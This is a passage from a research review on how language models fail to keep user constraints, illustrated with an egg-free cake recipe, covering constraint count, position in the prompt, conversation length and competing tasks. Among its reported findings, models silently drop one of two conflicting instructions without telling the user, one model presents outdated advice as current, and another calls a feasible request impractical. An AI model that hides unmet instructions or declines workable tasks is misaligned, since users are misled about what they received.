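| Weak models | 5% | almost never |
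| Average of the two groups | 40% | 5.0% |
| Product rule applied to the 40% average | | 0.07% |

The overall average hides the fact that nearly all the successes come from the strong models. A single model would produce the same figures if half the requests contained only easy constraints and the other half only hard ones. But if every request had four easy and four hard constraints, the model would almost never meet all eight.

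Differences between models explain part of the gap in Vasileva's results. If we apply the product rule to each model's own rate at eight constraints and then average the results, we get about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. The rest of the 5.7% must come from differences between requests or from failures that occur together.

Failures sometimes occurred together. A refusal fails almost every constraint, and a response with the wrong number of sentences can fail several rules that depend on the sentence count. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures in about 600 pairs of constraints and found an average of 0.067, where 0 means no connection. This is small for a pair, but it has a larger effect over eight constraints. In a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model where every pair has that correlation, the chance of meeting all eight rises from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

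Another of Vasileva's comparisons is weak evidence about independence. Vasileva multiplies the constraints' average pass rates and subtracts the product from the actual joint success rate. The difference is largest, at 26 points, for requests with a single constraint, which has no others to be independent of. The difference arises because the averages include longer requests, where models did worse, and Vasileva also attributes it to the base rates.

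The product rule therefore explains why joint success falls steeply, but applying it to an average gives bad forecasts. A developer who wants to know how often a model meets eight particular constraints has to test it on those eight.

### One to three constraints in a conversation

Xu and colleagues found the same fall in joint success with far fewer constraints, but no fall in p. Their benchmark, COMPLEXIF, spreads the constraints over a conversation and grades only the last reply, which must meet all of them. One model played the user, and another wrote the earlier replies. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

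In one half of the benchmark, programs check 1,245 tasks with one to three formatting rules each. On average, the 14 models met every rule in 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The pass rate for individual rules did not decline in this way and stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding rules doesn't make each rule harder to meet, and only gives a model more chances to miss one.

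The task selection may partly explain this. A very hard rule can pass the filter on its own if the strong model follows it once in eight attempts. It is less likely to pass alongside two others, because the model must then follow all three in the same reply. The tasks with three rules may therefore contain easier rules, which would hide a fall in p. Three rules is also a small load. In Vasileva's test, Claude 4.7 Opus met a larger share of constraints when it had three than when it had one, and the share fell only as more were added.

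COMPLEXIF also gives better evidence on independence, because Xu and colleagues tested the product rule separately for each model. All 14 models did better than the rule predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, met single constraints 40.7% of the time. The product rule therefore predicts that it would meet three together 6.7% of the time, but it did so 15.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some tasks being hard for every constraint in them, which concentrates failures in those tasks.

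The other half of the benchmark is closer to what people ask for. Its 1,471 tasks have rubrics with items such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope, and LLM judges grade most items. Models met 90.6% of these items, against 37.5% of the formatting rules. Tasks average 6.8 items, so under the product rule about half the replies would meet every item. On average across models, about 65% did, again because misses cluster in the same replies. The rate fell from 75.7% on tasks with up to three items to 28.3% on those with 15 to 20.

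Content requirements like these are more likely to define a request than formatting rules are, so the high rate is encouraging. But even with a 90% average, a response can miss a crucial requirement, as one of the failures shows. The system prompt stated that the model's knowledge of social media trends ended in early 2023 and instructed it to admit this if asked about later ones. The user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, offered hashtags and included an emoji, but presented its advice as the latest. It met five of the six items but left out the admission that would have warned the user not to rely on the answer.

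Reasoning before answering helped the models follow the formatting rules. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's task-level pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. The average response grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model room to plan and check its answer. In Vasileva's results, the extra room seemed to matter more than the planning. An instruction to plan changed little, while a larger token allowance raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit from three constraints to five.

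### Near misses and missing items

Many failures in these tests, like many in FAITHQA, are near misses rather than omissions. In one COMPLEXIF task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light". Vasileva reports a partial-credit score as well as a pass rate, and the two often differ widely. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of responses passed.

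*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords. IFScale counts missing keywords separately from altered ones, such as "customers" for "customer". The best of 20 models included 68% of the keywords when given 500. Kutomanov notes that most of the errors at high keyword counts were missing words. IFScale is therefore better evidence than the other tests are that adding constraints can cause real omissions.

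Its scores are already out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. Three of the original models performed much as they had in 2025, but newer ones included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the list to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000.

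The newer models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Arize ran fewer than a hundred trials of GPT-5.5 and of DeepSeek, so the limits are approximate, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 thus handled 5,000 constraints in one test and reached its limit at seven in another. Scoring explains part of the difference, because a report with 99% of 5,000 keywords lacks about 50 of them and would fail Vasileva's all-or-nothing standard. But most of the difference comes from the constraints themselves. A model can include a keyword by writing one word anywhere in the report, but to write exactly 50 words it has to keep count throughout. Vasileva found that compliance also fell most for rules like this,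 which need tracking from start to finish, as requests grew.

The number of constraints is a poor measure of a request's difficulty unless the constraints are all equally hard. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o was given one rule at a time and avoided commas in every response, but wrote the right number of sentences in only 73%. Requests with more constraints can also be harder for other reasons. In FAITHQA, for example, the questions with more constraints were also about more obscure subjects.

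Kutomanov tried to remove this problem by using only one kind of rule, which was to replace a particular word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 such rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. That figure is easy to interpret, but it is weak evidence of how many constraints a model can follow in a recipe, where the constraints differ in kind and the text has a purpose.

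Someone asking for a cake recipe rarely sets more than ten conditions, and most of them are easier to meet than keeping a running word count. On this evidence, the number of conditions is unlikely to be why a current model adds eggs to a recipe that should have none.

### Which constraint gives way

The number of constraints also can't explain why the missing one should be the one that matters. If a reply misses one of ten constraints at random, it will miss the egg rule a tenth of the time. Models may seem to drop the crucial constraint more often than they do, because people are more likely to notice when it's missing. A host will remember the eggs but may never notice that the steps weren't numbered. But if models really do lose defining constraints more often than others, there must be a cause other than the number of constraints.

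Vasileva looked for such preferences with 444 impossible requests. In one, the model had to include the word "telephone" and avoid the letter "e". Any response has to break at least one of the rules, so the results show which rules models keep. All 15 models leaned the same way:

| Rule that models kept more often | Rule that they gave up |
|---|---|
| Include certain words (73–100%) | Avoid a letter that those words contain (0–7%) |
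| Use no digits (84–91%) | Include numbers or equations written in digits (0–4%) |
| Alternate short and long sentences (56%) | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter (7%) |

The results in all three rows are consistent with models keeping the rule that needed the smaller change to ordinary prose. An essay can easily include one more word, but few essays avoid a common letter. Most essays contain few digits anyway, and their sentences vary in length. This account is simpler than Vasileva's inference from the second row that models keep prohibitions over requirements. It also fits the first row, which contradicts her inference because models kept a requirement and broke a prohibition.

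Adding constraints hardly changed the outcome, which depended far more on what each rule demanded. When Vasileva put the conflict between required words and a forbidden letter into requests with two to six further rules, models still included the words 82–89% of the time and avoided the letter 0–4% of the time.

One of the impossible requests resembles the cake problem more closely. The model had to rank animals such as a rabbit, a raccoon and a raven without using the letter "r". It gave the correct ranking in 33% of responses and obeyed the ban in 7%. Naming the animals requires the forbidden letter, much as an ordinary cake recipe requires eggs. Vasileva used only three versions of this request and notes that the result needs replication. The comparison is also imperfect because, unlike an egg-free cake, a ranking of those animals without an "r" is impossible.

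Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, studied conflicts of a more practical kind, where a developer's standing instructions say one thing and the user says another. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposing rules, such as at least 10 sentences against fewer than 5. To find out which rule a model favours by default, they put both in the user's message, tried both orders, and computed

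constraint bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂).

R₁ and R₂ are the shares of responses that obey only the first rule and only the second. If 60% of responses are in lowercase, 20% are in capitals and the rest are mixed, the bias towards lowercase is 0.5. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 or −1 means that all the responses obeying only one rule obey the same one.

All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and omitting keywords to including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that such shared preferences come from the models' training text, most of which is in lowercase. This agrees with the pattern in Vasileva's conflicts. Other preferences varied between models. Qwen-7B strongly favoured answers under 50 words and Llama-8B answers over 300. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

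When the developer's instruction contradicted the user's, responses rarely mentioned the conflict. The share that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen-7B to 20.3% for Llama-70B. In the rest, the user would have received an answer with no sign that the model had not followed one of the instructions.

The way a prompt presented a rule also affected whether the model followed it. Geng and colleagues attributed one of two opposing rules to a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, and the other to a minority. Among responses that obeyed exactly one of the rules, GPT-4o mini followed the majority's 77.8% of the time. It followed the developer's rule over the user's only 47.5% of the time. So a model can break a rule that matters to the person who set it, and wording unrelated to a rule's importance can make the model more likely to follow it.

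Models don't always obey prohibitions like the egg rule, despite the preference for leaving keywords out. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that in long conversations, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33%, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. Of Vasileva's 36 constraint types, the closest to the egg rule is a ban on a particular word. Models obeyed it 98% of the time on its own and about 87% of the time in requests with eight or more constraints. But a model can obey such a ban by accident if it would not have used the word anyway. Cake recipes usually include eggs, so the model has to depart from the usual recipe to leave them out. If models tend to drop the rule that requires the larger departure, the egg rule is at risk even when it is the only special condition in the request.

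A single added preference can also make a model leave out important content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with cues that the user liked short answers, and measured how often they left out information the user needed for a decision. The rate ranged from 23% for Haiku to 68% for Gemini. When the models determined what the answer had to contain before writing it, Haiku's rate fell to 10% and Gemini's to 44%. All five rates were still 7 to 28 percentage points higher than without the cues.

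## Position in the prompt and the length of the conversation

A host planning a party with a chatbot might mention in the first message that one guest can't eat eggs, then ask for a cake recipe thirty messages later. Or the guest might have mentioned it in a reply that is halfway down a long list the host pasted in. In both cases the egg rule is in the context window, and the request may have few other conditions, but the rule is far from the request or surrounded by a lot of text. Most research on whether this matters has tested how well models look up facts. Tests of how well they follow constraints are more recent, and their results vary more.

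### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the experiment that made the problem widely known. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, and gave each one to a model together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others came from a search for passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The researchers then moved the answer passage to different places in the list and compared the results. With 20 passages, two of the models scored as follows:

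| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Claude-1.3 also did best when the answer was at either end, but its scores differed by only about four points. Even in 2023, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

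In a second experiment, the models had to find one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the code was in the worst position, but the model found every code when the researchers put the question both before and after the list. These models process text in order, so a question that comes only at the end can't affect how they process the list. The same problem arises when a host mentions the eggs before asking for a cake. Repeating the question did little for the Wikipedia passages, though, where the model had to judge relevance and not just match a code.

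Looking up a fact is also an easier test than applying a constraint. The need for the fact is clear from the question, whereas a model can write a fluent cake recipe without using the egg rule. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in memory systems, which recalled an allergy when asked about it but seldom applied it to a recipe.

### Newer models and longer prompts

Later tests don't always find a U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long prompts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

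*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers placed a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added irrelevant text until the prompt filled between 6% and 100% of the model's context window. The U-shaped pattern, with better results at the beginning and end than in the middle, appeared in prompts that filled up to half the window. In longer prompts, the advantage of the beginning faded while the advantage of the end remained. A fact in the first message may therefore lose its advantage as the conversation fills the window. Position made little difference to a model's reasoning once the model had found the relevant text.

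Training can reduce the weakness. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, as it received more training on long texts. The model was initially worst at retrieving facts located 30% to 80% of the way through a prompt, but its retrieval from that range improved as training went on. The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle when models worked with words or paragraphs but highest there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The study attributes the second result to shallow cues, such as overlapping words, rather than better comprehension. A literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the bias differs between models and can be marginal in practical search settings.

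These tests moved a fact around, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the request itself. They put a school maths problem either at the end of a prompt or in the middle, and filled the rest with similar problems and their solutions, with similar problems without solutions, or with unrelated prose. Four of the nine models were recent releases:

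| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |

Three of the four models had no real trouble with a long prompt full of solved problems, but all four did much worse with a far shorter prompt full of unsolved ones. Unrelated prose, tested only on the five older models, did little harm to most of them. At 64,000 tokens, three of the five scored within four points of their end-of-prompt results, although the small Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 points.

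In the older models, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but the difference suggests that the models often solved a neighbouring problem instead. Correctly solving the wrong problem is close to an omission failure, because the reply is coherent and accurate but doesn't answer the request.

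Position may not be the whole cause, though. A model that simply answers the last unsolved problem in the prompt will be right only when the requested problem comes last. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of position from interference by similar questions. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. When they put a second copy of the requested problem at the end of the 8,000-token prompts, all nine models came within four points of their usual end-of-prompt scores, but this would happen under either explanation.

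### Why position might matter

Some recent theory traces the U to the models' design. In a typical language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called *causal masking*. Each layer also passes a token's existing information directly to the next layer and adds to it, through a *residual connection*.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that two features of the transformer architecture produce a U-shaped bias toward the start and end of the prompt before any training. Early tokens feed into everything that follows, so their information can reach the end of the prompt by many routes. The last token has a direct route to the output through the residual connections. A token in the middle has fewer routes than the first token and lacks the last token's direct route.

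Chowdhury first works out the effect of masking alone. Let x be a token's position, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, the influence of position x on the final output is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, so position doesn't matter. With two layers, it equals ln(1/x), which is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way into the prompt, 0.69 for one halfway through and 0.11 for one at 90%. Stacking layers therefore favours the beginning. Adding residual connections produces a separate spike at the very end.

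An untrained 24-layer model showed the U shape that Chowdhury had predicted. After training, the U remained, with additional peaks where one document ended and the next began. The experiment measured how strongly a small change to each input token would affect the model's final state, not whether the model used a fact correctly. Chowdhury describes the U as a baseline that training can partly work around.

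Other theoretical work supports parts of this account. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already linked the bias to causal masking and to how models encode word order. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds residual connections to these two factors, and its predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 pairings of models and datasets. But *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) points out that neither masking nor residual connections alone guarantee a U-shaped bias in every trained model. That fits the results for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, which did as well in the middle of a long prompt as at the end when the surrounding problems had solutions.

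### Dilution

A long prompt could weaken a constraint wherever it stands, because attention weights add up to one. The model gives each earlier token a score s and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)).

Suppose a single token carries the egg rule and scores 5, while 1,000 other tokens score 0. Since e^5 is about 148 and e^0 is 1, the egg token gets 148 / (148 + 1,000), or about 13% of the weight. With 35,000 other tokens, it gets about 0.4%. This dilution can explain why longer prompts are harder, but not a U-shaped effect of position, because the formula contains no term for position.

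Real attention can avoid dilution because the scores depend on the text. If the model gives the egg token a score of 15 when it begins the list of ingredients, that token gets about 99% of the weight even among 35,000 others. Models also run many copies of the attention mechanism in parallel in every layer, and a single copy that picks out the egg rule may be enough to pass it on. Liu and colleagues note that attention can technically retrieve any token in the context.

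Similar text is a bigger problem than length in this calculation. Suppose the prompt has only 1,000 other tokens, but 100 of them also score 5 because they concern other guests' diets. The egg token's share then falls from 13% to just under 1%. This is a toy example, but in Zhang and colleagues' results, too, similar maths problems did far more harm than unrelated prose. A long discussion of balloons and invitations should therefore threaten the egg rule less than a short prompt with a dozen different diets in it.

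### The order of constraints in a list

Two studies tested whether a constraint's place in a list of instructions affects compliance, and they reached different conclusions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 prompts from a benchmark called MOSAIC. Each prompt asks for a business text, such as a marketing email for a savings account, with 1 to 20 constraints. The constraints cover both format and content, such as describing the product's features correctly or giving a reason for every claim.

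The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more often with constraints near the start of the list, which is a *primacy effect*. Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with those near the end, which is a *recency effect*. However, Gemini and Claude did much worse with the 20th constraint than with the 19th. Purpura and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may explain these patterns, but they can't check this for models whose designs are secret.

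The way they calculated compliance by position could produce a primacy effect where none exists. The score for the first place includes every prompt, while the score for the 20th includes only prompts with 20 constraints. Suppose a model meets 95% of constraints in lists of up to ten and 85% in longer lists, and order makes no difference. If all list lengths are equally common, compliance will be 90% for the first place and 85% for the 20th. Nearly all the models tested did worse when a list had more than 15 constraints, so list length may explain some of the apparent primacy. It can't easily explain the recency effects, because it pushes the scores in the opposite direction.

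In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy gave each of 538 IFEval tasks ten compatible formatting rules in random order and tested five open models. They found no consistent relationship between a rule's position and compliance, and the models generally followed the middle rules at least as well as the first or last. Vasileva and Xu and colleagues also found no clear effect of position in their benchmarks.

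These results don't necessarily contradict MOSAIC. If one model favours the start of a list and another favours the end, order matters for each but there is no consistent pattern across them. The distances are also small, since ten one-sentence rules may take up a couple of hundred tokens, while Liu and colleagues' prompts with 20 passages averaged nearly 3,000. In a cake request of a few sentences, where the egg rule appears probably makes little difference.

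### Prohibitions and requirements over 25 turns

In a conversation, a rule can end up thousands of tokens behind the latest message. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, by Yeran Gamage, measured what happens to formatting rules as a conversation grows. Twelve models each helped investigate a simulated fault in a web application. In its second turn, each model read a document with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After the model had worked further on the fault, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

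The study had three arms, which differed only in the software tools available to the model. In the first, the model had three basic tools. In the second, it also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. In the third, it received 20 descriptions of roughly similar length that contained only neutral monitoring terms. This padding control was meant to show whether any harm came from the amount of text or its content.

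The study's main result, the fall from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, comes from one model, Mistral Large 3, and one prohibition, the ban on bullet points. The requirement that held at 100% was the incident number. Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models. In the arm with no extra tool descriptions, their compliance at the shortest and longest conversations was:

| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 | Turn 25 | Incident number: turn 5 | Turn 25 | Closing tag: turn 5 | Turn 25 |
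|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% | 43% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The decline for Mistral and Qwen is too large to be chance, even with only 30 trials per figure, but it comes mostly from the rule against bullet points. Both models largely kept following the other four prohibitions, although Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Requirements sometimes failed too, as Qwen often left out a required closing tag. Gemma followed every rule at every length without the extra descriptions and broke the bullet rule only twice with them. It is not known why Gemma was more resilient.

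The rule that decayed most probably required a large departure from the model's usual style, since models tend to use bullet points when they summarize a technical incident. A request for an egg-free cake arguably requires a large departure too, but a ban on the word "however" does not, and models broke that ban far less often. This would fit the results of Vasileva's impossible requests, where models gave up the rule that required the bigger change to ordinary prose.

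Gamage attributes the decay to dilution, and a regression across the models links failures to the number of tokens in the context, not the number of turns. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B received the neutral padding used as a control, and in those two the content of the added descriptions accounted for most or all of the extra failures. None of the three models with a recorded decay received it, so the cause of their failures remains uncertain.

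A different explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. A reply that follows a requirement, such as including the incident number, gives the model an example to copy. A reply that obeys a prohibition, such as one on bulleted lists, gives it no such example, and a reply that breaks the prohibition gives it a list to copy. Nemotron's results fit this explanation, since its use of the incident number rose from 37% to 100% as the conversation went on. Qwen's use of the closing tag doesn't fit, because it fell. Replacing the earlier replies with ones that followed every rule would help to separate the two explanations, but Gamage leaves that experiment to future work.

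### New and old constraints over 50 turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rules over longer conversations in *SEQUOR*. They collected constraints such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns from real chats, and kept 1,446 after removing unsuitable ones, including those that models tend to follow without being told. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a user with a particular job and interests asks about everyday activities. An LLM judge checked every reply from 11 models against the rules in force at that point.

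Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user gave one constraint at the start, and by 38% when the user gave three. It fell by 63% when the user began with one and added two more along the way. The 63% drop partly reflects the growing number of constraints, since a reply at turn 50 had to meet three and a reply at turn 1 only one. But even with all three in force, the models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, declined by up to 12% with a single constraint and by 40% when constraints accumulated.

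Some of the early constraints may have been cut from the prompt. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the researchers dropped its oldest part, which could include the message with the constraint. These cuts can't explain the results in another set of conversations, where the user added or replaced constraints at random. Every active constraint there had appeared within the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27%.

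When the user replaced the constraint with a new one every five or ten turns, accuracy returned each time to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then declined again, often faster than before. The time since the user stated the constraint therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of text, because if length alone made models ignore constraints, accuracy on the new one should have been low at turn 41 too. Copying earlier replies can't be the only cause either, because the models followed the new constraint after dozens of replies written without it.

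If a host asks for an egg-free cake in a single short message and gets a recipe with eggs, the position of that requirement is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Position is a more plausible reason if the host mentioned the eggs many turns earlier, or if the requirement appears among similar details about other guests. Even then, some models make this mistake much less often than others.

It is hard to say how strongly this applies to the egg rule, because the rules in both conversation studies concern form and style. Canaverde and colleagues deliberately left out constraints on content. A ban on bullet points applies to every reply, so the model has many chances to break it and then copy the mistake. The egg rule is irrelevant to thirty messages about balloons and invitations, and then applies once. By then the model has no earlier recipes with eggs to copy, but also no earlier replies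 that took the guest into account.

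## Workload and reasoning while the answer is written

Even a recent, clearly worded constraint that is the only special one in the request may have to compete with other tasks. For example, a host might ask in one message for an egg-free cake recipe, the total cost of the ingredients and a timetable for the afternoon. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which could help or hinder them in following the constraint.

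### A second task in the same request

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something later, such as taking a cake out of the oven after forty minutes. People forget more often when they are busy with something demanding. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether models behave similarly.

Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 rule types. Each prompt combined a writing task with a rule, such as an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task, which was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five school maths problems, or a news article to summarize. The experiments covered three models and more than 8,000 prompts, and programs checked the responses. The drop in compliance is

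Δ = CR(I alone) − CR(I + T),

where CR is the share of responses that follow the rule, I is the original prompt and T is the added task.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
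| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Mittal gives the range of drops as 2 to 21 points, although the detailed results run from 1.1 to 19.5. Compliance fell in every case, but not steadily. DeepSeek and Llama complied more with three maths problems than with one. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

Compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of the response. When Mittal added one maths problem, compliance with a rule to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. However, each rule type was tested with only six prompts, so a 17-point drop reflects a change on just one prompt.

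Many of these failures are also debatable. One prompt was for a rap about Alexander the Great, with instructions to finish the song with "Peace!" and add no further words, and the added task was to summarize a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which the program counted as a failure. In another case, the model gave exactly three dog names as bullet points, as required, but failed because it then listed the steps of a maths problem with dashes.

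Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In up to 169 of them, going by Mittal's descriptions, the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in another. Some are real lapses, as when DeepSeek avoided commas in a rewritten sentence and then used two in the arithmetic. But in many, the model seems to have applied the rule only to the task the rule came with, which is often what a user would want. For example, a host who asks for an egg-free cake and a breakfast menu may be happy with omelettes on the menu.

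A smaller experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence that workload matters. Its prompts listed up to five rules for the response and included as many as three maths problems. With five rules, adding three maths problems lowered o4-mini's task-level pass rate from 55% to 32.5% and Llama's from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%.

Adding a formatting rule also lowered accuracy, by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single maths problems. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three problems with a rule. With five problems and a rule, its accuracy was 54%. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 27% the rule caused.

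### Reminders

Mittal also made the rule more prominent by putting it at the start of the prompt, under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ending the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than it had been with no added task.

This simple fix may be less complete than it looks, because the new prompts also left out the original writing task. The model only had to answer a trivia question in capitals, whereas before it had to write an article in capitals and then answer the question. The average response to the trivia prompts shrank from 558 tokens to 248, which left less text in which to break a rule. It was also now clear which task the rule covered.

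In the experiment with up to five rules, half the prompts ended with a general reminder and the other half were otherwise the same, which isolates the reminder's effect. The reminder raised the average task-level pass rate by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. For particular combinations of rules and maths problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30, though Mittal tested only ten prompts per combination. A closing line that mentions the eggs might work better, but Mittal didn't test reminders that name the rule.

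### Prohibitions and the model's habits

Prohibitions held up best in Mittal's tests, but in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, the ban on bullet points decayed most as conversations grew. The egg rule is also a prohibition, so it matters which result applies to it.

Mittal explains this by saying that a ban on commas applies at every token, so the model can enforce it constantly, while a required ending comes long after the instruction. But the ban on bullet points and the rule to write everything in capitals also apply throughout a response. The bullet-point ban failed, and compliance with the capitals rule fell by 17 to 22 points in Mittal's own test.

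Another explanation is that a rule is at risk when it forbids what the model would normally do. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this directly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Rana collected 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and measured the probability P₀ that the model would give that word. Rana then repeated each prompt with an instruction not to use it. The chance that the model used it anyway was roughly

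1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)).

The formula gives about 6% for a word the model would otherwise have used 10% of the time, and 39% for one it would have used 90% of the time. It predicts averages much better than results for single prompts. In 27% of the prompts where the model broke the ban, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. Leaving the word out of the instruction might avoid this, but some constraints, such as "egg-free", are hard to express without naming what is forbidden.

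Rana's test is harsher than the cake request because egg-free cakes exist, but a model that can't say "Paris" has no good one-word answer. Code generation is a more practical case, since a programmer can usually do the same job in several ways. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against it, however those rules were expressed in the prompt.

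*LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) includes a real user's request for a humorous Twitter post with no hashtags. All four models tested added hashtags, including GPT-4-Turbo, which ended its post with "#NoTagNeeded".

But models can often override a habit. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), they played Taboo, a game where a player has to describe a word without using a list of obvious clue words. Only 25% to 34% of their descriptions would have passed when the models weren't given the forbidden words, but the small Gemma 3 4B passed up to 98.5% of the time when it was given them.

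The ban on commas doesn't fit the habit explanation well either. Ordinary prose is full of commas, yet in Mittal's experiment with several rules, all three models obeyed this ban every time. Perhaps leaving out a comma takes little effort, while avoiding bullet points changes the layout of a whole report. Mittal also used single requests, while Gamage used conversations of up to 25 turns. Habit explains more of the results than the difference between requirements and prohibitions does, but not all of them. It suggests that the egg rule is riskier than a ban on a word the recipe would never have contained.

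### Reasoning before the answer

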